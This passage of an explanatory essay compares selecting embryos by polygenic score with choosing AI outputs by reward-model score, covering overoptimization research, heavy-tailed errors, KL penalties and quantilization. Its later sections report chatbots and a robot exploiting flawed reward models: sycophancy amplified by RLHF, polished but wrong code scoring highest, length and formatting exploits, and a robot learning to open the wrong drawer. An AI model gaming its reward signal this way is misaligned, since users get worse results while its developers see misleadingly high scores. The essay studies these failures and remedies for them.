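That is the opposite of the error for red cell distribution width, where the score overstated the chance of an extreme outcome. The choice of scale may explain part of the difference. Mefford and colleagues kept BMI on its usual scale, where high values spread out further than low ones, while Souaiaia and colleagues first converted every trait to a normal distribution.

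The two directions can seem to give conflicting results for a single trait. Women with very early menopause have scores closer to the average than expected, which makes the score look weak in that tail. Yet Mefford and colleagues found that the 5th percentile of age at menopause changed by 0.33 standard deviations per standard deviation of score, compared with 0.23 for the average. A low score was thus more informative about the risk of an early menopause than about the typical age.

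None of these studies measured how far the average trait in the top 0.1% of scores falls from the predicted line, although existing data would allow it. With the height score that explains 31.6% of the variance, the top 0.1% of 100,000 people should average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in height. Those 100 people are enough to measure the group's average to within about 0.16 standard deviations.

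## Can polygenic scores be trusted for genomes no one has yet had?

Almost every child has a genome that no one has had before, but few have a polygenic score outside the usual range. If a couple with average scores picks the highest-scoring of ten embryos, its score will be about 1.1 standard deviations above average, or near the 86th percentile. Researchers have data on many thousands of adults with similar scores. Some people want to go much further by editing hundreds of variants at once or by selecting embryos over many generations in the laboratory. Those methods could produce scores higher than anyone has ever had, so any prediction about the resulting children would be an extrapolation.

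### What choosing among embryos can gain

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, define the gain from selection as the difference in the trait between the top-scoring embryo and the average embryo. For normally distributed scores, the expected gain is

σ × δ × m / √2.

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation in the population, and m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The score's accuracy within families is δ, the number of standard deviations by which the trait differs between siblings whose scores differ by one population standard deviation. The formula includes √2 because scores vary half as much among siblings as in the population, measured by variance. If a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers,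 δ equals the correlation between score and trait in the population.

The 2019 score for height explained about 24% of the variance, so its correlation with height was 0.49. With a standard deviation of 6 cm and five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is 6 × 0.49 × 1.16 / 1.41, or 2.4 cm. The score for IQ explained only about 4% of the variance, which gives an expected gain of 2.6 points. Karavani and colleagues got about 2.5 cm and 2.5 points when they simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults.

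Choosing from a thousand embryos would give only about twice the gain of choosing from ten. Selecting for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. If a couple gives equal weight to four unrelated traits, each one improves by half as much as it would if they selected for it alone.

Karavani and colleagues tested this on 28 large families, with an average of nearly ten adult children each, because nobody could wait for embryos to grow up. They treated each family's children as a set of embryos from which the parents had chosen the one with the highest polygenic score for height. That child was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families and was shorter than the family average in 5. On average, the top scorer was 3 cm shorter than the tallest sibling.

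The theory predicted almost exactly these results, so they don't show that the score failed. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven children from each family, the top scorer was the tallest 31.5% of the time, compared with a predicted 33.4%. The formula therefore describes the average gain well, even though the result for any one family is very uncertain. In one example, a couple of average intelligence uses a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ to choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The child has an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125, and about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

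### Accuracy between siblings

A polygenic score can predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings, because some of its accuracy among strangers comes from family circumstances that correlate with certain genetic variants. Siblings share most of those circumstances, and each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants.

Herasight, a company that screens embryos, tested a new score for cognitive ability this way in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. In UK Biobank, results on a short reasoning test rose by 0.406 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score, so the score explained 16.4% of the variance. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the increase was 0.355 standard deviations, only about 12% lower.

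The test has just 13 questions, and the scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.61. An embryo's DNA can't affect its luck on a future test, so Herasight divided 0.355 by the square root of 0.61 and got an estimate of 0.456 for the underlying ability's δ. The table compares the gains in IQ points that several estimates imply.

| Basis of the estimate | δ | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
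|---|---|---|---|
| Score available in 2019 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Herasight's score, on the short test | 0.355 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Common variants, siblings compared | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight's score, corrected for test error | 0.456 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Common variants, strangers compared | 0.57 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

The two rows on common variants are upper limits. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen calculated a limit of 9 points for ten embryos, based on the finding that common variants explain about a third of the variance in intelligence among unrelated people. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that the limit should be based on data from siblings, where the best estimate was 14% of the variance. That gives a limit of about 6 points.

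Herasight's corrected figure exceeds Gusev's limit of 14%, but the two may be compatible. Before the correction, Herasight's score explains 12.6% of the variance between siblings. If the tests behind Gusev's limit were equally noisy, the same correction would raise the limit to 23%. According to a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, Gusev called the correction a "fudge factor." But the method is standard, and a separate analysis that combined several cognitive tests gave a similar δ of 0.44. The result depends on the estimate of the short test's reliability. If that were really 0.8, the gain from ten embryos would be 6.5 points instead of 7.4.

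Independent evidence is less favourable. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), at King's College London, found that about half of the predictive power of scores for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. This may be partly because scores often draw on studies of how long people stayed in education, which depends heavily on family circumstances. Herasight left those studies out, but it has not published its score's weights, so outsiders can't calculate the score to check its accuracy.

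Companies can also make the same accuracy sound more impressive by comparing the best embryo with the worst instead of the average. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scorers, it requires a δ of 0.44, close to Herasight's corrected figure. If it is the gap between the highest scorer and the average, it requires a δ of 0.88, far higher than that of any published score. Gusev objects to comparing the best embryo with the worst because no couple faces that choice. Without the score, they would pick an embryo more or less at random, so the relevant gain is about half the gap between best and worst.

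For diseases, the gain also depends on the threshold doctors use for diagnosis. In Gusev's simulation, choosing among ten embryos lowers body mass index (BMI) by only one or two points but cuts the risk of a BMI above 40 by almost 45%. Many of the people who no longer exceed that threshold have gone from 41 to just under 40, which hardly improves their health. According to *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, researchers have tested very few disease scores between siblings.

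### Leaving the natural range

In February 2025, *How to Make Superbabies* started a long debate on LessWrong. Its pseudonymous author, GeneSmith, and a cofounder are trying to develop gene editing for embryos. They estimate that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above its parents', while 500 edits would add about 50 points. GeneSmith later said that corrections to their model had raised the estimate for editing to about 85.

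Raising IQ from 100 to 150 through a polygenic score would require a genome no one has yet had, even though about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150. With a δ of 0.456, a gain of 50 points requires a score 7.3 standard deviations above average, while the highest score expected among 8 billion people is about 6.4. People with an IQ of 150 today mostly have much lower scores, and the rest of their advantage comes from rare variants, upbringing and luck. A gain of 85 points would require a score more than 12 standard deviations above average.

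Repeated selection would raise polygenic scores in steps. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the highest-scoring embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again, without waiting for any embryo to become an adult. If each round picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos and their scores kept varying as much as before, six rounds would be enough to pass the highest score of anyone in the world.

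GeneSmith recommends not going much beyond natural variation in the first generation, because little is known about the side effects of doing so. Still, the forecast of 50 points assumes that genetic effects that add up in ordinary people will keep adding up in genomes no one has yet had.

### Does additivity continue?

Supporters of this assumption point out that most of the genetic variance researchers have measured is additive, meaning that each variant contributes about the same amount whatever other variants a person has. They also argue that because reproduction reshuffles variants every generation, one that helps only in combination with certain others will spread slowly. The variants that became common should therefore mostly be those that help regardless of which others are present.

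But a trait can have almost entirely additive genetic variance in a population and still stop increasing when trait-raising variants are added beyond that population's range. Let A be the sum of a person's variant effects, in standard deviations from the average, and suppose the trait's genetic value is A − A²/10. The second term contributes 2% of the genetic variance, so 98% is additive. The table shows what happens at more extreme values of A.

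| Sum of effects, A | Trait if effects keep adding up | Trait with the slight bend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Large studies could probably detect a bend this strong, and the search described earlier for curvature in cognitive scores found nothing significant. But the response could stay linear up to +4 and then level off, as electricity demand might once every air conditioner is running. Only about one person in 32,000 has a sum of effects above +4, so population data would contain almost no sign of the leveling off.

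The curve could also bend upward. A statistician who works in the pharmaceutical industry pointed out on LessWrong that five variants that each add 1 point to an IQ of 100 are nearly indistinguishable from five that each multiply it by 1.01. With 500 such variants, the first model adds 500 points and the second more than 14,000. The example overstates the problem because the proposed edits are worth about a tenth of a point each. At that size, 500 edits would add 50 points under the first model and 65 under the second.

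Overshooting is a more serious worry. Suppose many variants raise the level of a brain chemical that is slightly too low in most people. Each one helps, and because nobody carries very many, their effects add up in the data. Someone who received all of them could end up far above the best level. Another commenter compared this to basketball, where a height of 2 metres is a great advantage over 1.7, but someone 2.6 metres tall could hardly play.

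Defenders reply that much genetic variation consists of slightly harmful mutations that evolution has not yet removed, and that repairing a fault can't overshoot in the same way. They also argue that human intelligence was still evolving quite recently, so many helpful variants have not had time to become universal. Both sides could be right about different variants. The more the score relies on variants that adjust a balance rather than ones that do slight damage, the sooner the gains should run out, but nobody knows the proportion of each.

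### One very tall man

The supporters' best-known human example is Shawn Bradley, a 2.29-metre-tall former professional basketball player. Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues (2018), in *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height*, calculated his polygenic score from 2,910 variants. His height was 8.6 standard deviations above the average for American men. His score was higher than those of all 1,020 other people in the comparison, and 4.2 standard deviations above their average score.

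The 2019 score has a correlation of 0.49 with height, so a man 8.6 standard deviations above average in height should have a score about 4.2 standard deviations above average. Bradley's score is very close to this linear prediction. However, the researchers chose him for his height, so his case is evidence about the scores of very tall people, while a gene editor needs to know the height of people with very high scores. His score was also within the natural range. At that correlation, a score of 4.2 predicts a height about 12 cm above average, while Bradley was 52 cm above average.

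The measurement has problems too. Sexton and colleagues' own score predicted only 10 mm of extra height for Bradley, and among 407 of the comparison people its correlation with height was 0.06, which was not significant. They read his DNA with different equipment from that used for the comparison people. He had two different versions of a variant at about 15% more sites than their average, both among variants that raise height and among those that lower it. Tallness doesn't explain a surplus in both directions, so part of his unusual score may come from the difference in methods. GeneSmith agreed in the debate that the case was not enough evidence.

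### What breeders have shown

Farm animals and crops provide stronger evidence. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, equivalent to a person more than 4 metres tall. They did this mostly by combining existing variants rather than relying on new mutations. Researchers in Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896, and in a hundred generations they raised it from about 5% of the kernel to about 20%.

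So the natural range is not a hard limit on what existing variants can do. But breeding does not show that a score fitted to the founders could have predicted the result. Breeders change the animals a little in each generation, see how they turn out and drop the lines that do badly. Those who use genetic predictors keep refitting them to recent animals, because the predictors lose accuracy over time. As selection makes some variants nearly universal, they stop explaining differences between animals, and other variants matter more. Someone who makes 500 edits in one step, using effects estimated in today's population, gets none of these corrections. *How to Make Superbabies* acknowledges that breeders had many generations to check their methods.

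Karavani and colleagues point out that selection has also harmed the health of broiler chickens and dairy cattle. GeneSmith answers that breeders care about health only when it affects productivity, while parents would give health much more weight. That is a fair reply for known illnesses, which a score can include, but not for harms that appear only in genomes no one has had, because there are no cases from which to estimate them.

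### Markers and causes

Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect on the trait. They are markers, which predict the trait because people usually inherit them along with a nearby variant that does affect it, so editing only the marker would not change the trait. This hardly matters for choosing among embryos, because siblings inherit long stretches of DNA whole, and the marker and the causal variant nearly always come together.

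The link between a genetic marker and the variant that causes the effect differs between populations, which is one reason scores lose accuracy in people of other ancestries. Herasight built its score from data on people of European ancestry, and the score kept only about two-thirds of its effect among African American children. Repeated selection would also weaken the link, because each new round of eggs and sperm gives neighbouring variants another chance to separate.

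GeneSmith and the cofounder tried to allow for this with fine-mapping, a statistical method that estimates which of several neighbouring variants causes an association. The pharmaceutical statistician replied that the winner's curse probably still inflated their estimates, which needed heavier shrinkage. The cofounder answered that the statistician had misdescribed the method, which has no fixed cutoff for keeping or discarding effects. The statistician accepted part of this but still thought the estimates needed more shrinkage, and guessed that about two-thirds of the effects were not causal.

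Herasight's score lost only 12% of its accuracy when it was used to compare siblings. It should have lost most of its accuracy if most associations came from family background, so most of the score's signal probably comes from DNA that siblings inherit. But sibling comparisons can't show which variant in an inherited stretch of DNA causes the effect, and anyone editing a genome has to know that.

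### The scale runs out

An IQ score is a ranking, unlike a height measured with a tape, which works for people of any height. Test makers give the test to a sample of people and set the average score to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. An IQ of 175 is five standard deviations above average, which corresponds to about one person in 3.5 million. A sample of 2,000 people would probably include two or three above 145 and nobody above 160. GeneSmith thought researchers could validate tests up to 150 or 170 at most.

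This affects both the prediction and the test of it. The effects in a polygenic score are estimated from people whose IQs lie mostly between 70 and 130, and they describe how those people differ from one another. An IQ of 185 would put someone among the top 60 or so people in the world on whatever the test measures. Even if the variants' effects still added up at that level, there would be no established true value, V, for the score to predict.

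### Experiments that would decide it

Existing data can test polygenic scores only up to the edge of the natural range. Among UK Biobank's roughly 500,000 members, about 16 should have scores more than 4 standard deviations above the mean for any given trait. Researchers could check whether the trait still rises linearly with the score among the highest scorers, preferably by comparing them with their siblings. GeneSmith proposed checking accuracy at different scores and looking for similar evidence in livestock.

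Plants and animals would allow a test much further from the training data. Researchers could fit a predictor to the founders of a breeding line, leave it unchanged and compare its predictions with the actual descendants after 5, 20 and 50 generations. If breeders have kept seed or DNA from old generations, this might not require new breeding. The test would show how far a score can be extended before it fails, but not why it fails.

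Experiments on edited animals could distinguish the possible reasons for a shortfall. Researchers could give groups of mice 10, 50, 100 or 200 edits, drawn at random from one list of variants predicted to raise body weight. If two-thirds of the edits changed only markers, every group would get about a third of its predicted gain. If the edits changed causal variants but their effects stopped adding up, groups with few edits would get nearly all of their predicted gain, while groups with many would fall short. A commenter on LessWrong suggested a similar design for human babies, with some receiving 10% of the known edits for intelligence, others 20% and so on.

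If body weight in mice rose linearly with polygenic score, the editors' forecast would be more believable for height than for intelligence, which may depend more on keeping many processes in balance. Comparing edited children with their unedited siblings would settle the question for intelligence, but it would take decades and require a test that remains accurate at the top of the scale.

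## What happens when the highest-scored AI output is chosen?

A developer can have a chatbot write thousands of answers to one question, score them all and keep the best, whereas a clinic may have ten embryos to choose from. If a program can check the answers, the developer also learns within minutes how good the chosen one is. Researchers can therefore measure how the chosen answer's quality changes as they select further into the tail, which nobody can yet do with embryos.

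### How a reward model learns to score

The scores come from a reward model. Developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then show people, or another AI model, pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer the judge prefers. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores S fit those choices according to

P(judge prefers a to b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(S_a − S_b))).

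Judges should prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time, and one with a four-point lead 98% of the time. The true value V is what the developers want, such as a correct program.

Most of these pairs consist of ordinary answers, but developers then use the scores to get answers that score unusually high. In best-of-N, they leave the chatbot unchanged, draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the chatbot step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-N can only pick answers that the original chatbot might have written, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original would practically never write. The reward model can therefore end up scoring answers much further outside its training range under reinforcement learning.

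### The average value of the winner

Rank all the answers a chatbot might give to a prompt by score, and let u be the share that score below a given answer. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at that percentile. An answer at percentile u wins if the other N − 1 answers all fall below it, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N answers could be the winner. The winner's average true value is therefore

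W(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, taken over u from 0 to 1.

When the highest-scored of N outputs is chosen, its expected true quality is a weighted average of true quality over all score percentiles, and the weights shift towards the top as N grows. The probability that the chosen output comes from the top fraction δ of scores is 1 − (1 − δ)^N.

| Candidates, N | Winners from the top 10% of scores | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% |
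|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% | 23% |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used percentiles in this way to analyse best-of-N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and Gui and colleagues based their tests on that analysis. Percentiles are practical because they do not change when the scores are stretched or squeezed. A developer who knows which of 256 answers to each prompt are correct can also calculate W(N) for every N up to 256 without drawing more answers.

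The same weights apply to any other property of an answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies them to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers, best-of-N makes them more common. The paper reports that sycophantic answers tended to score higher on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts.

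### Why more candidates can give a worse answer

One more candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. For any percentile u, the chance that the current best lies below u and the new candidate lies above it is u^N (1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q that the new candidate jumps over gives

W(N + 1) − W(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

None of these weights is negative, so adding candidates can lower W only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises. A fall in the middle of the score range may not lower W, because a rise at higher scores can outweigh it. At N = 64 the weight peaks near the 98.5th percentile of scores, so whether another candidate raises or lowers W depends mainly on the slope of Q around there.

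Suppose the chance that an answer is correct rises steadily with its reward model score, from 40% at the lowest scores to almost 80% at the 99th percentile, but is only 20% in the top 1%. A random answer is correct 59% of the time. The chance that the highest-scored of N answers is correct peaks at 71% when N = 7, then falls to 51% at N = 64 and 25% at N = 256. A developer who draws 256 answers would therefore do much better to pick one at random, even though higher scores do go with a higher chance of being correct for 99% of answers.

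Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for W: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising and then falling, or falling and then rising. These are the only possibilities if Q has at most one turning point. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that W never has more turning points than Q.

When a scorer can only accept or reject answers, accuracy levels off as the number of candidates grows. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If 30% of answers are correct, and the scorer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then 79% of accepted answers are correct. The scorer can't rank the answers it accepts, so adding candidates can't raise accuracy above 79%. With ten candidates, accuracy is 78%, compared with 97% for a perfect scorer. False rejections do less damage, since a scorer that rejected half of the correct answers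 but never accepted a wrong one would approach 100% accuracy as the number of candidates grew.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or falls beyond about 64 to 256 candidates, but offers no data for it. The turning point depends on where Q bends, which can be anywhere. A test on a limited pool can also miss a bend that matters only for larger N, as with the rare Cauchy errors described earlier. For example, if a reward model is badly wrong about one answer in 100,000, the accuracy of the highest-scored of 256 answers changes by at most 0.26 percentage points.

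### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) systematically measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true value V. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons. As they selected harder for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but V rose and then fell.

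They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original chatbot's. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, then averages over the answers in the new distribution. For best-of-N this is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 2.5 at N = 32 and 10 at N = 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in V followed

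d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. A reward model whose best N is 32 would therefore lose its entire benefit at about N = 60,000.

The formula d(α − β ln d) fitted the results for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same score, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of selection in both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small model, reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in V.

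Larger reward models had a smaller β, so V fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but V peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Ordinary regression to the mean can't explain the fall, because the expected true value keeps rising with the score when errors are independent and normal. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit. Their setup left out another source of error, the difference between the 6-billion-parameter model's scores and what people want.

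Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to see how much additional data would help. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded V at the best N for each. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

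Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit of this form for normally distributed true values. If true values have standard deviation σ, no method of selection can gain more than

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A second limit, σ√(2K), applies when the KL divergence is at most K, so searching harder eventually stops helping unless the data grow as well. The logarithm makes extra data expensive. When pM is large, doubling the limit takes about the fourth power of the original amount.

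### Simulations, mathematics and code

In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, heavy-tailed errors eventually made quality fall as N grew, but a higher correlation between score and true value delayed the fall and made it smaller. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. Quality fell most when errors were normally distributed but largest for the worst answers. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations, to well below the average quality of a randomly chosen answer.

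Simulations can't show which errors real reward models make, so the researchers also used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four chatbots. Thirteen reward models had scored the answers on five kinds of task: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and short Python programs. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, the researchers compared the four highest-scored answers to each prompt with all 32.

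In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top four were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in Python programming:

| Reward model | How often it ranked a correct program above a wrong one | Best N | Loss from the best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
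| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Six failures in 65 is a low rate, but all six were among the 13 reward models tested on code, so nearly half of those models failed. Only Eurus-7B clearly showed the classic pattern in which choosing from more candidates first helps and then hurts. Four of the six made results worse as soon as there was a second candidate to choose from, and all six ranked programs about as well as chance or worse.

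The wrong programs that scored highest were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, document the function and come with an explanation, but less likely to include examples or tests. How often the top-scored programs were correct also depended on which chatbot wrote them. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

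For a longer search, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 easier ones. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the 16 combinations showed a fall in accuracy too large to be chance. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored answers to the competition problems without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points. The bend in Q was clear in this case, because the top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average.

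An unfamiliar format, rather than the missing questions, may have caused much of the fall. In the failing version, the answer stood alone as if a user had sent it. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted, the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. With the question present, Tulu-3 peaked at N = 64 and lost only 0.5 points by N = 256, which could also be chance.

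Gao and colleagues routinely found a fall, while Gui and colleagues rarely did. One reason may be that Gao and colleagues searched further. The KL divergence is 2.5 for the best of 32 outputs and 4.5 for the best of 256, while Gao and colleagues went up to 10. Most of their reward models were also much smaller.

### Why staying close to the original may not help

In reinforcement learning, developers usually try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty. They train the chatbot to maximize its average score minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the original chatbot. This should keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

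Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, a chatbot can reach any average score while staying within any limit on KL divergence from the original chatbot, however small. It does this by very rarely giving an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that the original chatbot's answer scores above t is 1/t³. A new chatbot gives answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is about the new probability times the logarithm of how much that probability has grown, or 10⁻⁵ × ln(10¹³) ≈ 0.0003. By comparison, picking the better of two answers from the original chatbot gives a KL divergence of 0.19.

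Raising the threshold t further reduces the KL divergence needed to increase the average score by a given amount, because the probability that must be moved above t falls much faster than the logarithm grows. This reduction disappears with an exponential tail. Scores above t then have an original probability of e^(−t), so the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and raising the average by 10 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large t is.

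If errors are heavy-tailed and true values are light-tailed, the new chatbot is no better than the original on average, because nearly all its answers are the same as the original's. If errors and true values are both light-tailed and independent, and true values have no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the average true value grow without limit.

The first result shows that such a chatbot exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence, which could still improve true quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a set level. Once the score is very high, such training can raise it more by making the chatbot's rare exploits more extreme and reducing quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

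Gao and colleagues had already found little benefit from the penalty. In their experiments, V depended only on how much KL divergence the chatbot had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two reward models' score distributions. One model was based on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, but the data were not enough to determine whether the tail was truly heavy.

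Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, an automated search also looked for strings that Starling scored highly. The best string it found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. The low-KL exploit in the theorem was therefore not available, at least through any string this search found.

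Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they guarantee good choices only if the error is also independent of the true value. Starling 7B-alpha, the reward model in the bottom row of the table above, shows how much this independence matters, since its choices made programs correct 16.5 points less often. Across the 65 pairs, the spread of the top scores predicted failure no better than chance. Testing requires comparing the scores with correct answers, because the distribution of scores alone does not show which answers are at the top.

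The tail can also differ between prompts, so Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate it separately for each one in *Best-of-Tails*. But they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to a fixed maximum, so their results aren't relevant to the theorem about unlimited scores.

### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

The 13 reward models in the public data date from 2024 or earlier. The newest that Gui and colleagues tested were three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, released in 2025. None showed a clear fall up to N = 256 on either set of mathematics problems, even without the questions. A fall therefore seems uncommon in mathematics when best-of-N uses a recent reward model and a few hundred candidates. The evidence for code is older and much worse, and it doesn't cover these three models. Tests with checkable answers are also weak evidence about advice or conversation, where the reward model and its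 judges may both overrate flattering answers.

Reinforcement learning remains a more serious concern. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes overoptimization as a persistent challenge. The reward model usually stays fixed, so its scores become less reliable as the chatbot changes during training. The paper lists length, formatting and emojis among the features that chatbots learn to exploit.

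Training a robot with a recent reward model can make a specific failure more common even as success rises, which a curve of average quality would miss. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a 2026 reward model that judges camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same fault.

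Robometer had passed the usual check by scoring a success above a failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures did not outscore successes, but training made them more common because they scored far above the failed attempts they replaced. The same happened on a physical robot, where the share of trials that ended with the wrong drawer open rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer's scores.

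## How can choices based on extreme scores be made safer?

Shrinkage corrects the forecast for a top-scored case, but if all the scores are equally noisy, the same case still ranks first. When the highest scores belong to misread exam sheets or to polished but wrong programs, the user has to choose differently or get better scores. Most proposed remedies make the choice depend less on the score, and a few improve the score.

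### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule called quantilization. It requires a base distribution, which is a source of usually acceptable actions, such as things a person might do or answers a chatbot normally gives. A quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses only from the top 1% of answers, and each of these becomes 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm therefore can't rise more than a hundredfold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the general rule that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

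Suppose one chatbot answer in a million would cost a company $1 million, so the expected cost of a random answer is $1. If the answer is instead picked at random from the top-scoring 1% (q = 0.01), the expected cost is at most $100, and it reaches $100 only if every harmful answer is in that 1%. This limit holds even if the user doesn't know which answers are harmful or why they score well. Always choosing the highest-scoring answer could pick a harmful one every time, at a cost of $1 million each. *Embedded Agency* compares the random method to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe.

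Like a quantilizer with q = 0.01, best-of-100 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. But it picks answers at the 99.0th percentile of scores on average, while the quantilizer picks them at the 99.5th. Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit gets a higher average score than the quantilizer, as *When to use quantilization* explains.

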